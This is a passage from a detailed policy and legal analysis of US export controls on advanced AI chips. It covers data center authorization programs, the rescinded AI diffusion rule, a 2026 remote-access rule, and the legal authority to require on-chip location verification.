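The customer list is also the least reliable part of the operator's reports. An intermediary could rent the chips in its own name, and the operator might not discover whom it was renting them for. The operator could then unknowingly give BIS a false list.

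Companies that re-exported chips to approved data centers had to report quantities and recipients twice a year, so BIS could have compared their reports with the operators' and noticed if a supplier reported sending 8,000 chips but the operator reported receiving 7,500. This would not have caught the Saudi manager, because the company received all 8,000.

### Universal and national status under the diffusion rule

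The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the program after three and a half months with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. It extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, added controls on the weights of some closed AI models, and made approved data centers part of a much larger licensing system.

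*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) explains that the rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies kept nearly unrestricted access to computing power, China and other embargoed countries remained cut off, and the more than 120 countries in between faced limits on how much they could import.

BIS also split Data Center VEU status into universal and national types, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). A universal validated end user could use a single authorization for its data centers in many countries, which suited large cloud companies, while a national one received approval for a particular country. The Census Bureau created separate license codes for the two types in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), so officials could have identified these shipments in companies' export filings.

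The universal status came with conditions on where a company put its chips. These included giving BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building a data center in a new one, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that publishes customs regulations. BIS could then require a license or add conditions for that country.

A company based in one of the closely allied countries could also place at most 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside that group. The limit counted total processing performance, so faster chips counted for more. For example, a company that owned 400,000 H100s could have placed up to 100,000 of them outside the group. Because the limit was a percentage, adding computing power inside the group raised the amount allowed outside it.

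To check this limit, BIS would have needed to know how many chips the company, its parent, and its subsidiaries owned worldwide, so inspecting one data center in Brazil would not have been enough. A complete chip registry like the ones CNAS and the Future of Life Institute had recommended could have provided the total. Without one, BIS would have had to rely on the company's figures.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and validated end users had until January 15, 2026, to meet its baseline security obligations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The firm's summary of the main changes lists new licensing requirements, the controls on model weights, the updated data center program and several license exceptions, but no on-chip mechanism. Neither the 60-day notice nor the 25 percent limit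 depended on such a mechanism.

### Rescission without a replacement

The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime and planned to replace it (Snyder, 2025, *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*). According to Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks, BIS objected that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

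The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In August 2026, CustomsMobile still showed the detailed requirements for data center operators seeking universal validated end user status, although BIS had promised not to enforce the system that included that status.

This also complicated the 2024 program. Because the diffusion rule had amended it, BIS could not in practice drop the 2025 changes without leaving operators unsure which version applied. BIS had expected ten applicants, but no known public record names a data center that received the status under either version.

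BIS continued to rely on information about facilities. In guidance issued with the May 2025 announcement, it advised exporters to get a written statement from the data center that the buyer could operate there and that the building could run the servers. It also advised extra review of data centers with more than 10 megawatts of power for such servers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power roughly 7,000 of them.

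Checking the power supply can expose a false address, because an office building could not power thousands of chips. But the Malaysian smuggler had found a real data center, so a statement from its owner might have made his story more convincing.

The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule also gave Chinese companies a way to get advanced chips. In May 2026, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said these companies' overseas subsidiaries could buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips without a license. He thought they had done so "very likely at scale", according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. BIS issued new guidance to stop the shipments, but the guidance did not require data centers to switch off chips they already had or suppliers to stop servicing them.

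The administration also applied facility conditions to sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule on sales of certain chips to Chinese buyers that required the recipient to show it had sufficient security procedures. The rule also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chip. The test would confirm the chip's performance, which determines which export rules apply, but would not help anyone locate the chip later.

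Another plan reported in March 2026 would have set conditions based on order size. According to *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, a buyer of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips would face a simpler process, while a buyer of 200,000 or more would have to invest in American data centers and might have to accept on-site inspections. The rule that followed in November took a different approach.

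### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, an export license controlled where a chip went but generally not who used it over the internet. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

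The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The administration's rules now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then NVIDIA's former chief executive.

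Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license for chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and BIS will review license applications case by case.

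"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, added up across the chips to which those companies have access. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The threshold is equivalent to 750 H100s, or about three of the 256-chip fixed sets that BIS described in October 2023. At 40 percent utilization, that many H100s could do a training run the size of GPT-3's in 12 days but would need about four years for one the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. Because the threshold is set in terms of performance, it does not loosen as chips get faster, and a customer renting chips five times as fast would reach it with 150.

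A Chinese company might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of ten data centers. BIS would add the chips together if the data centers were linked, meaning they shared resources, balanced workloads and replicated data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). Data centers run by ten unrelated operators might not meet that definition. The company would then have to split a training run across slow connections. This is inefficient, but the same low-communication methods that weaken a fixed set make it easier.

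The rule also covers changes in how chips are used after export. If a data center receives its chips for European customers and later rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the owner or operator then needs a license, even if it was not a party to the original sale. This gives BIS legal authority over chips already abroad, but BIS still has to find out about the change. Operators already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

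An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for their users. Such a company could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. The operator could notice this only if it knew what its customer was doing, and cloud providers had told BIS in 2024 that they usually could not see that.

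BIS separately required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The first monthly reports were due on December 1, 2026, according to Gayed. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without an application like the one in the 2024 rule, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for a license.

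The rule rescinded the diffusion rule. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, reports that BIS also removed the Data Center VEU provisions, which would end the 2024 program too. BIS mentions the diffusion rule in its summary, but not the program. If Gayed is right, the Saudi company would again need ordinary licenses. It would also have to keep its Chinese customers below 750 H100s in total, or seek a license to serve them.

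### Where facility conditions work, and where they fail

BIS could impose conditions on data centers immediately. The 2024 rule took effect the day it was published, while the secure chips CNAS had proposed that January had not yet been developed. An operator can restrict physical access, check its customers and admit inspectors whether its chips are new or five years old. Chipmakers don't have to redesign their chips or persuade foreign buyers that the hardware contains no hidden controls.

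The methods were also familiar, since companies already kept export records and officials already visited foreign buyers. The older program for factories in China had given BIS long experience approving a site and then allowing repeated shipments to it. That experience is only partly relevant because Samsung used the equipment itself under that program, while a cloud company may rent its chips to hundreds of customers who change every month.

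Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, rented NVIDIA servers to Chinese customers. An application like the 2024 validated end-user application would have required it to disclose its owners and list Alibaba among its customers. But Megaspeed never had to apply, because companies could export chips to Singapore without a license in 2024.

Because the program was voluntary, it was bound to miss companies that planned to divert chips. Such a company would avoid an application that let four departments examine its owners, customers and security, and would buy through a country or reseller that required none of this. Screening ten trusted data centers could speed up legitimate trade, but it did nothing to stop a smuggler in Malaysia. A mechanism installed in every exported chip would at least stay with the chip when it reached buyers whom officials had never vetted.

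The November 2026 rule closes part of the gap because it applies whether or not operators volunteer, but it still depends on what they and their suppliers know. A shell company with hidden Chinese owners could rent chips without giving the operator an obvious reason to suspect it, so BIS requires data centers and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership. How well they do this will vary, and an operator has a financial reason not to investigate its own customers thoroughly.

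Inspections can catch some of those who lie, but BIS has few people to carry them out. Visiting each of 200 data centers once a year would mean about four visits a week, not counting return trips to investigate suspicious reports. CSET also found that inspections never located more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks, which counts against relying on inspections alone.

Officials can also fail to act on what they learn. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that, after the November rule took effect, members of Congress were examining whether the administration had mishandled a chip-diversion investigation involving NVIDIA and Singapore. A location alert would have gone to the same officials. Only a mechanism that stopped the chip automatically, such as an expired operating license, would not have depended on them to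 act, and even then someone would have had to decide not to renew the license.

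## Whether existing law allowed Commerce to require security features in chips

None of the data center rules required a change to a chip. The Commerce Department would have needed authority from Congress to require one. Existing law probably allowed it to make a security feature a condition of exporting a chip, but no law clearly allowed it to require the feature in every chip, including those that American companies buy and use in the United States.

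Suppose a rule requires every exported data center chip to support location verification. A California company designs such a chip and has TSMC make it in Taiwan. It ships 1,000 each to a cloud company in Germany, one in Malaysia and one in Texas. Another 1,000 have been running in Malaysia since 2024.

BIS can control the chips for Germany and Malaysia even if they never enter the United States, because its foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology, software or equipment.

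Commerce could rely on ECRA, IEEPA or the Defense Production Act, or ask Congress for a new law. Each would reach different chips:

| Law | Exported chips | Chips sold at home | Chips already sold | Foreign-made chips under the direct product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA | Yes, as a condition of export | No | Mainly on resale or re-export | Yes |
| IEEPA | Probably, in a declared emergency | Only with a foreign interest | Partly | Probably |
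| Defense Production Act | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only, from companies within US reach |
| New statute | Yes | Yes | Possibly, at a cost | Yes, if Congress includes them |

### Three ways to use ECRA

ECRA is the first law to consider because the rule concerns exports. In the law's central section, *Authority of the President*, Congress directs the president to control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" under US jurisdiction. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country.

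Commerce could start with an exemption, since ECRA lets it "create, as warranted, exceptions to licensing requirements". BIS would have used this power to exempt fixed sets. This is the safest option legally because companies that get the exemption have no reason to sue and the rest are no worse off than before.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites as a precedent BIS's 2016 decision to let companies send controlled technical data abroad without a license if they encrypted it to a high standard. Burga writes that all the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard. BIS made the decision two years before Congress passed ECRA, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't settle what ECRA allows.

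Commerce could also make the feature a condition of a license. ECRA expressly allows "conditions or restrictions" on licenses and other authorizations, and BIS has already used this power for location verification. Burga explains that under the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, a data center operator seeking national validated end-user status had to be able to verify that its chips had not left the approved country. BIS named signal-delay checks as one possible method. BIS abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, so no court considered the condition.

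The laboratory test that BIS has required since January 2026 for certain chip sales to China is another such condition. The administration also wanted 25 percent of the money from those sales. ECRA bars any fee "in connection with" a license application, so the administration instead collected the money through an import tariff when the chips arrived for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it debatable whether the tariff avoids the ban, which no court appears to have interpreted.

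The same ban could affect location verification. Commerce could probably require exporters to run their own verification servers, but charging them for a government-run service as part of a license application would be legally risky.

Exemptions and license conditions only work where an exporter needs a license. Since November 2026, exporters have needed one for many shipments to Malaysia, but not for ordinary shipments to Germany. To cover Germany, Commerce would have to require a license for data center chips worldwide and then exempt those that support location verification. An exporter could then add the feature or apply for a license to ship chips without it.

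Requiring security features in chips is the most ambitious use of ECRA, but there is a good argument that the law allows it. BIS already decides which chips need a license by their technical characteristics, and the diffusion rule had required a license for the most powerful ones worldwide. ECRA also lets Commerce "require measures for compliance with the export controls". A chip that can report its location is easier to keep out of China, even if it is first sold to a buyer in Germany.

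A chipmaker could answer that a location check does not change a chip's performance. The Congressional Research Service explains that ECRA is meant to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's "military potential", and a chip adds just as much with the check as without it. If Commerce denied every application for a chip that lacked the feature, the license requirement would in effect be a design requirement. Congress also told the president to maintain American leadership in technology, and a rule that sent German buyers to foreign suppliers might undermine that leadership.

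The case for the rule is stronger for Malaysia, where officials can point to actual smuggling, than for Germany. Commerce would improve its chances by explaining how chips sold to allies could end up in China and by approving some applications for chips without the feature.

Burga proposed a narrower version. The diffusion rule let a company in a middle-tier country receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license (26.9 million in BIS's measure of processing power). He wanted to reduce this to 200 (3.2 million) in countries with a high risk of smuggling, unless the chips had a government security certification.

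Under Burga's draft rule, chipmakers could qualify through location verification starting 60 days after publication, and starting ten months after publication, through features that limit a chip's usefulness. They would have to show that the features were costly to defeat. Burga opposed requiring every security feature in every exported chip because many features were not commercially ready, but he thought it would be reasonable to require signal-delay checks.

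### Chips beyond the reach of ECRA

ECRA would not cover the 1,000 chips for Texas. An American company buying chips for use in the United States is not exporting them, and "in-country transfer" refers only to transfers within a foreign country. The chipmaker might put the same firmware in all its products to save money, but ECRA would not require it to.

The 1,000 chips that have been in Malaysia since 2024 are harder for Commerce to regulate. If their owner sold them to another company there or moved them to Indonesia, ECRA would cover the transfer. The November 2026 rule also requires a license when a data center starts using its chips to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But if the owner keeps the chips and uses them as before, there is no new export for Commerce to control.

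Commerce would still have some leverage. New firmware sent from the United States to Malaysia is an export, so Commerce might allow updates only if they included location verification. Owners could keep the old firmware, but they would miss security fixes.

US jurisdiction over the new chips for Malaysia and Germany depends on the foreign direct product rule. Congress did not say in ECRA's central section that making a chip with an American machine brings it under US jurisdiction, but it did cover exports by "foreign persons" as well as Americans, and BIS had used the direct product rule for decades when Congress passed ECRA in 2018. The argument for jurisdiction is strongest for chips like NVIDIA's, which an American company designs and sells. A challenge would be more plausible from a foreign company that designs its own chip and has it made with American tools.

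### How a court would read ECRA

Until 2024, federal courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still give an agency discretion within limits that the courts enforce.

Courts no longer have to accept Commerce's interpretation of the Export Control Reform Act. This should make little difference to an exemption or a license condition, because Congress expressly authorized both. It matters more for a worldwide license requirement meant to make companies add a security feature. Commerce might rely on the act's final catch-all, which lets it take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law, but a court could read that phrase more narrowly than Commerce does.

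However, a chipmaker would have trouble getting a court to decide the question. *Loper Bright* is based on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which companies challenge agency decisions, and ECRA exempts Commerce's export-control functions from that act's provisions on judicial review. A company could still argue that Commerce had gone entirely beyond its authority under ECRA or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

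A chipmaker that needs BIS's approval for future sales also has a commercial reason not to sue. Commerce could therefore probably enforce a legally doubtful requirement for some time.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The administration stretched ECRA further on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by letter that it would need a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

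Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule. ECRA provides for such letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had sent them fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

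Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm wrote that using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner, regardless of country, was unprecedented.

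A more basic question was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer but not the model's weights. BIS had long advised that remote access of this kind was not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests Commerce could reply that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because someone can train a new model on a large number of its answers, a method called distillation. But BIS does not count it as an export when someone shows a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from that code to the source code. The essay calls the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

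Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat less critical of the government. He called the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought some AI answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. He doubted that this would justify blocking all foreign access, unless Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers.

An Anthropic customer sued on June 23. On June 26, Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, citing Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He ended the license requirement for both models on June 30, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. No court is known to have ruled on the government's theory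 during those 18 days.

A location requirement for chips would have a much better legal basis. A chip is a physical product that BIS already lists, and shipping it to Malaysia is plainly an export, so Commerce would not need to argue that a foreigner who merely uses the chip has received it. If Commerce wanted to cover every country, it would still face the same problem of breadth as in the Anthropic letter, because it would again have to explain why sales to close allies needed a license.

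Commerce's treatment of Anthropic suggests that it could get a security feature from a chipmaker without writing a rule. It restricted Anthropic's models, negotiated, and lifted the restriction after the company agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Commerce has already imposed one license requirement on NVIDIA by letter, Quartz (2026) reports. It could use another letter to make the company's optional location software a condition of export.

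Such a negotiation would avoid public comment and probably a lawsuit, but it would not give Commerce any new legal power. If a chipmaker refused to cooperate, the government would still have to defend the requirement under ECRA.

Other writers saw a wider change in how the government used its powers. An executive order from earlier that June had created a "voluntary framework" for the government to examine advanced models before release and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the president would have needed authority from an existing or new statute to make such a system mandatory.

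By August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* had called the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also described it as a licensing system in practice and noted that the government had not published the framework. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reported that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in October that export controls could keep AI companies in line.

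These developments are good evidence of what the administration thought it could do but poor evidence of what ECRA allows, because companies mostly complied and the government withdrew its most doubtful order.

### Emergency powers under IEEPA

IEEPA grants a broader list of powers than ECRA but sets more conditions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. He may then regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". These dealings include exporting, holding and using the property.

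The first condition is easy to meet in practice. After an older export-control law lapsed in 2001, presidents used an emergency declaration to keep the export regulations in force until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. BIS still listed both laws as authority in its *AI Diffusion Rule*.

New chips going to Germany and Malaysia also clearly involve a foreign interest, wherever they were made. The president may act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so an order could allow a company to export chips only if they support location verification.

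The law is less clear on chips already in Malaysia. IEEPA, unlike ECRA, covers "holding" and "use", so the president could act without a new shipment. But his power extends only to people and property under US jurisdiction. He could probably order an American cloud company to add location checks to its chips in Malaysia, or forbid an American chipmaker from servicing chips that lack them. A Malaysian owner with no American business could ignore such an order.

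IEEPA would usually not cover chips in Texas, because it requires a foreign interest in the property being regulated. A Saudi-owned data center there would meet that requirement, but an American company using its own chips to serve American customers would not. Lawyers might argue that the president could regulate the chips' importation because TSMC has an interest in them until it delivers them. But they would struggle to explain how imports from Taiwan contribute to the smuggling of other chips to China.

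In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The president had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" importation. The Court found that this power does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress and Congress delegates only in explicit terms.

The government could distinguish the case because a location requirement raises no money. The Court's official summary says IEEPA's powers include "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and telling an American company which chips it may ship abroad fits that description well.

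A chipmaker would point instead to the reasoning of Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect Congress to clearly authorize a power of great economic and political importance before a president uses it. They were also suspicious because no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly 50 years. Using it to require features in chips would be new as well, and the market for AI chips is very large.

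However, only those three justices relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the words in their ordinary sense. A software location check would cost far less than the tariffs, so a court might not consider it a major question. A requirement that every exported chip stop working without a current government license would be much more vulnerable.

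IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", such as publications. Harvard Law Review treats this as a limit that the export regulations lack, but ECRA bars Commerce from controlling the same materials. The limit might help an AI company, because its product answers questions in text, but it would be little help to a company selling hardware.

Commerce has little need for IEEPA to regulate new exports, since ECRA covers them without a declared national emergency. IEEPA's advantage is some additional authority over chips already abroad.

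### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The 2023 reporting duties were based on the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president obtain information from any person and "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as needed to administer the act or study whether industry can support national defense.

This power covers companies in the United States even when no export or foreign interest is involved. Commerce could ask the Texas data center where its chips are, and ask the California chipmaker what it knows about the chips in Malaysia, including those it sold years earlier. Getting answers from the Malaysian owner would be much harder.

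Requiring companies to report information does not require them to build anything. The best argument that Commerce could go further relies on the words "keeping of such records". On this reading, Commerce could require monthly records of each chip's location and let companies choose the method. Some companies with tens of thousands of chips might find signal-delay checks cheaper than sending people to read serial numbers.

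But a company could meet that duty with an ordinary inventory. If Commerce rejected inventories to force chipmakers to add a function, it would be using its power to collect information to dictate how products are designed. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have no reason to defer to Commerce's reading of the act, so the location rule would fail under this part of it.

The act's better-known powers don't allow Commerce to require security features. The president can require companies to fill defense orders first and can allocate materials needed for national defense. But he can't use these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. The lack of a location check doesn't make chips scarce, so it wouldn't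 justify that finding.

The government could also use the act to fund industrial capacity or commit to buying products that national defense needs. That might help pay for more secure chips, but private buyers could still buy ordinary ones.

### A new law and the wiretap precedent

Congress could remove most of these doubts by passing a law. It has required a built-in capability before, in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). As telephone companies moved to digital networks, the FBI worried that it would no longer be able to carry out court-approved wiretaps. Congress required telephone companies to ensure that their equipment was "capable of" letting the government intercept a particular customer's calls, and required manufacturers to supply the necessary features at a reasonable price.

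CALEA applied throughout the domestic market, but none of the three existing laws could require a chip feature that broadly. Congress could pass a similar law requiring location verification in every data center chip, including those used in the United States. The law could cover foreign-made chips by applying to imports as well as exports, and could incorporate the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that never enter the country.

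The Chip Security Act would be narrower because the committee text that Rehman quotes covers only chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one.

In CALEA, Congress specified what telephone networks had to do but barred law enforcement from requiring "any specific design". Industry could write its own technical standards, and a company that followed them was presumed to comply unless regulators found the standards deficient. A chip law could similarly require a reliable way to determine which country a chip is in while letting companies choose whether to use firmware or new hardware to do it.

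Congress also treated old equipment differently. It authorized $500 million to help pay for changes, and if the government did not pay to modify equipment installed by January 1, 1995, a telephone company could generally keep using it until a major upgrade or replacement. A chip law could treat American data centers the same way. It could restrict American companies from servicing the chips already in Malaysia, but it could not make a Malaysian owner install new firmware.

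The comparison is limited because telephone companies were already heavily regulated, controlled their own networks, and had no reason to defeat the wiretap function. Congress also required wiretaps to have a court order or other lawful authorization. If location data were collected from private American data centers under a chip law, the law would need its own limits on when officials could see the data and how they could use it.

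CALEA's history also supports some of the chip industry's objections. Telephone companies needed more time to comply than Congress had given them, and regulators extended the main deadline from 1998 to 2000. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and obtained information connected with court-ordered wiretaps. A location check would hold much less sensitive information than a wiretap system, but a mechanism that could disable chips would be a valuable target for hackers.

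Congress would need to define the covered chips carefully, as CALEA's later history shows. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband internet providers, although Congress had exempted "information services". A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006, largely by deferring to the commission's interpretation. After *Loper Bright*, Commerce could not expect the same deference if it tried to extend a law about exported chips to chips that stay in the United States.

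## Why officials did not mandate on-chip mechanisms

Commerce could probably have required exported AI chips to have a security feature without a new law, so legal limits do not explain why it never proposed a general requirement. Biden administration officials gave one reason in public, that nobody had shown the technology to work. Their other statements and decisions suggest several more.

### The reason BIS gave in March 2024

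On March 27, 2024, ten weeks after the comment period on question 2 closed, a reporter asked BIS leaders about tracking the location of exported chips and about building in mechanisms that would make the chips work only in ways the export rules allowed.

Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, said, "There's no technological silver bullet out there", according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). He said someone would have to show that a mechanism was "workable" before BIS would try to mandate it. In an earlier job at the Pentagon, Estevez had spent a lot of time trying to track sensitive items in shipping containers, which he said was "not as easy as we think".

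Matthew Axelrod, the head of enforcement at BIS, called the proposals "interesting". Thea Kendler, who in November had asked for help placing hard limits on the number of chips in a network, said BIS expected companies to check where their chips were going but was "not mandating that specific tracking".

No other public statement on whether to mandate on-chip mechanisms is known from any Biden administration official, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House staff. The evidence for every other explanation comes from what officials said about export controls in general and from how BIS used its time.

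Estevez's reason fits the published answers to question 2. RAND and the Future of Life Institute had offered concepts and a demonstration on an ordinary processor, but no company had publicly offered BIS a fixed set or any other product to approve.

His comparison to shipping containers is a poor one for location tracking, however. A container can spend weeks at sea without power or a network connection, while an AI chip in use has power and usually a connection. The H100 also already had a private key that could sign a reply. But a chip is harder to track because its owner may want to deceive the tracker.

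### Which functions were ready

Later technical assessments support Estevez much more on some mechanisms than on others. Location verification by signal delay was the closest to ready. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that companies already used the technique commercially and that developers had demonstrated it on H100s. According to AI Frontiers, NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate with a server.

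*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, similarly describes GPS, signal-delay checks and geofencing as relatively mature methods.

An operating license is less secure on existing chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it may be possible to add one through firmware and secure boot, but it would be "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". Security cameras or other ways of detecting tampering might make up for this, but installing them would require access to the building. That could work for an approved data center in Riyadh but not for chips smuggled to China.

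Other functions need new hardware. The same paper estimates that chips could locate themselves from cell towers and similar signals in two to four years, because they would first need antennas.

| Function | On chips already sold | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Probably, with new software or firmware | Proof that an owner could not extract the private key |
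| Operating license | Possibly, with new firmware | Resistance to a government laboratory |
| Signed count of operations | Partly, since high-end chips already measure much of their work | Protection against tampering with the count |
| Limit on connected chips | Only with weaker checks | Encryption of the fast links between AI chips, and a secure way to make repairs |
| Location from cell towers | No | An antenna |

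Even location verification depends on a private key that a chip's owner might extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. A working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, even as some owners tried to imitate the fingerprints.

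Mistakes are also much harder to correct in hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the security problems of on-chip verification "severe" and "unsolved". A manufacturer can fix some flaws with new firmware, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts for the life of the chip, and correcting it could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. This is a good reason not to mandate new circuits before anyone has tested them, but a weaker objection to a location check that a chipmaker can update.

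Some critics doubt location verification altogether. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is "not feasible at scale" because it would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. But checking only which country a chip is in would require much less, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's low cost estimate suggests.

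BIS moved away from Estevez's position within ten months, when its AI diffusion rule made location verification a condition of national validated end-user status. By then it must have considered the method workable enough for those who chose to seek that status, though it still did not require a location check in every exported chip.

Estevez had good reason to refuse to mandate a fixed set or a secure operating license in 2024. But that reason does not explain why BIS ran no public trial of location verification, which it could have done with a few willing chip owners and existing H100s.

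### Who would pay to prove that it worked

BIS had asked industry to develop a mechanism without offering to fund or test one, and without guaranteeing an exemption to a company that succeeded.

In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a CNAS working paper dated December 11, 2024, Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri recommended starting with functions that companies could implement immediately, such as checking which country a chip is in, and funding research on the rest. They warned that rushed mechanisms might force a choice between security and usability.

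The paper proposes dividing the research among existing public programs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would take on the riskiest early projects. The Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department program that helps move chip designs from laboratories to factories, would build prototypes. The National Semiconductor Technology Center, which Congress funded through the CHIPS Act of 2022, would support designs until industry could adopt them, perhaps through a "grand challenge" competition.

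One of the designs was a more flexible version of the fixed set. The exporter could update the limit on fast connections after selling the chips, so the limit would not become obsolete as training methods changed. In BIS's example, chips already sold would keep their original limit permanently. Allowing updates would also give attackers another target, because anyone who could forge an update could remove the limit.

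The second recommendation, conditional licensing, resembled the advance commitments that CNAS had proposed in January. For example, BIS might presume approval for chips going to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam if the chips had secure location verification, and presume denial otherwise.

Commerce would still have had to define "secure". CNAS suggested starting with FIPS 140-3, a NIST standard for security hardware, and working with industry to fill any gaps. The standard has four levels of increasing protection, and a chip going to an inspected data center might need a lower level than one going to a buyer Commerce did not trust.

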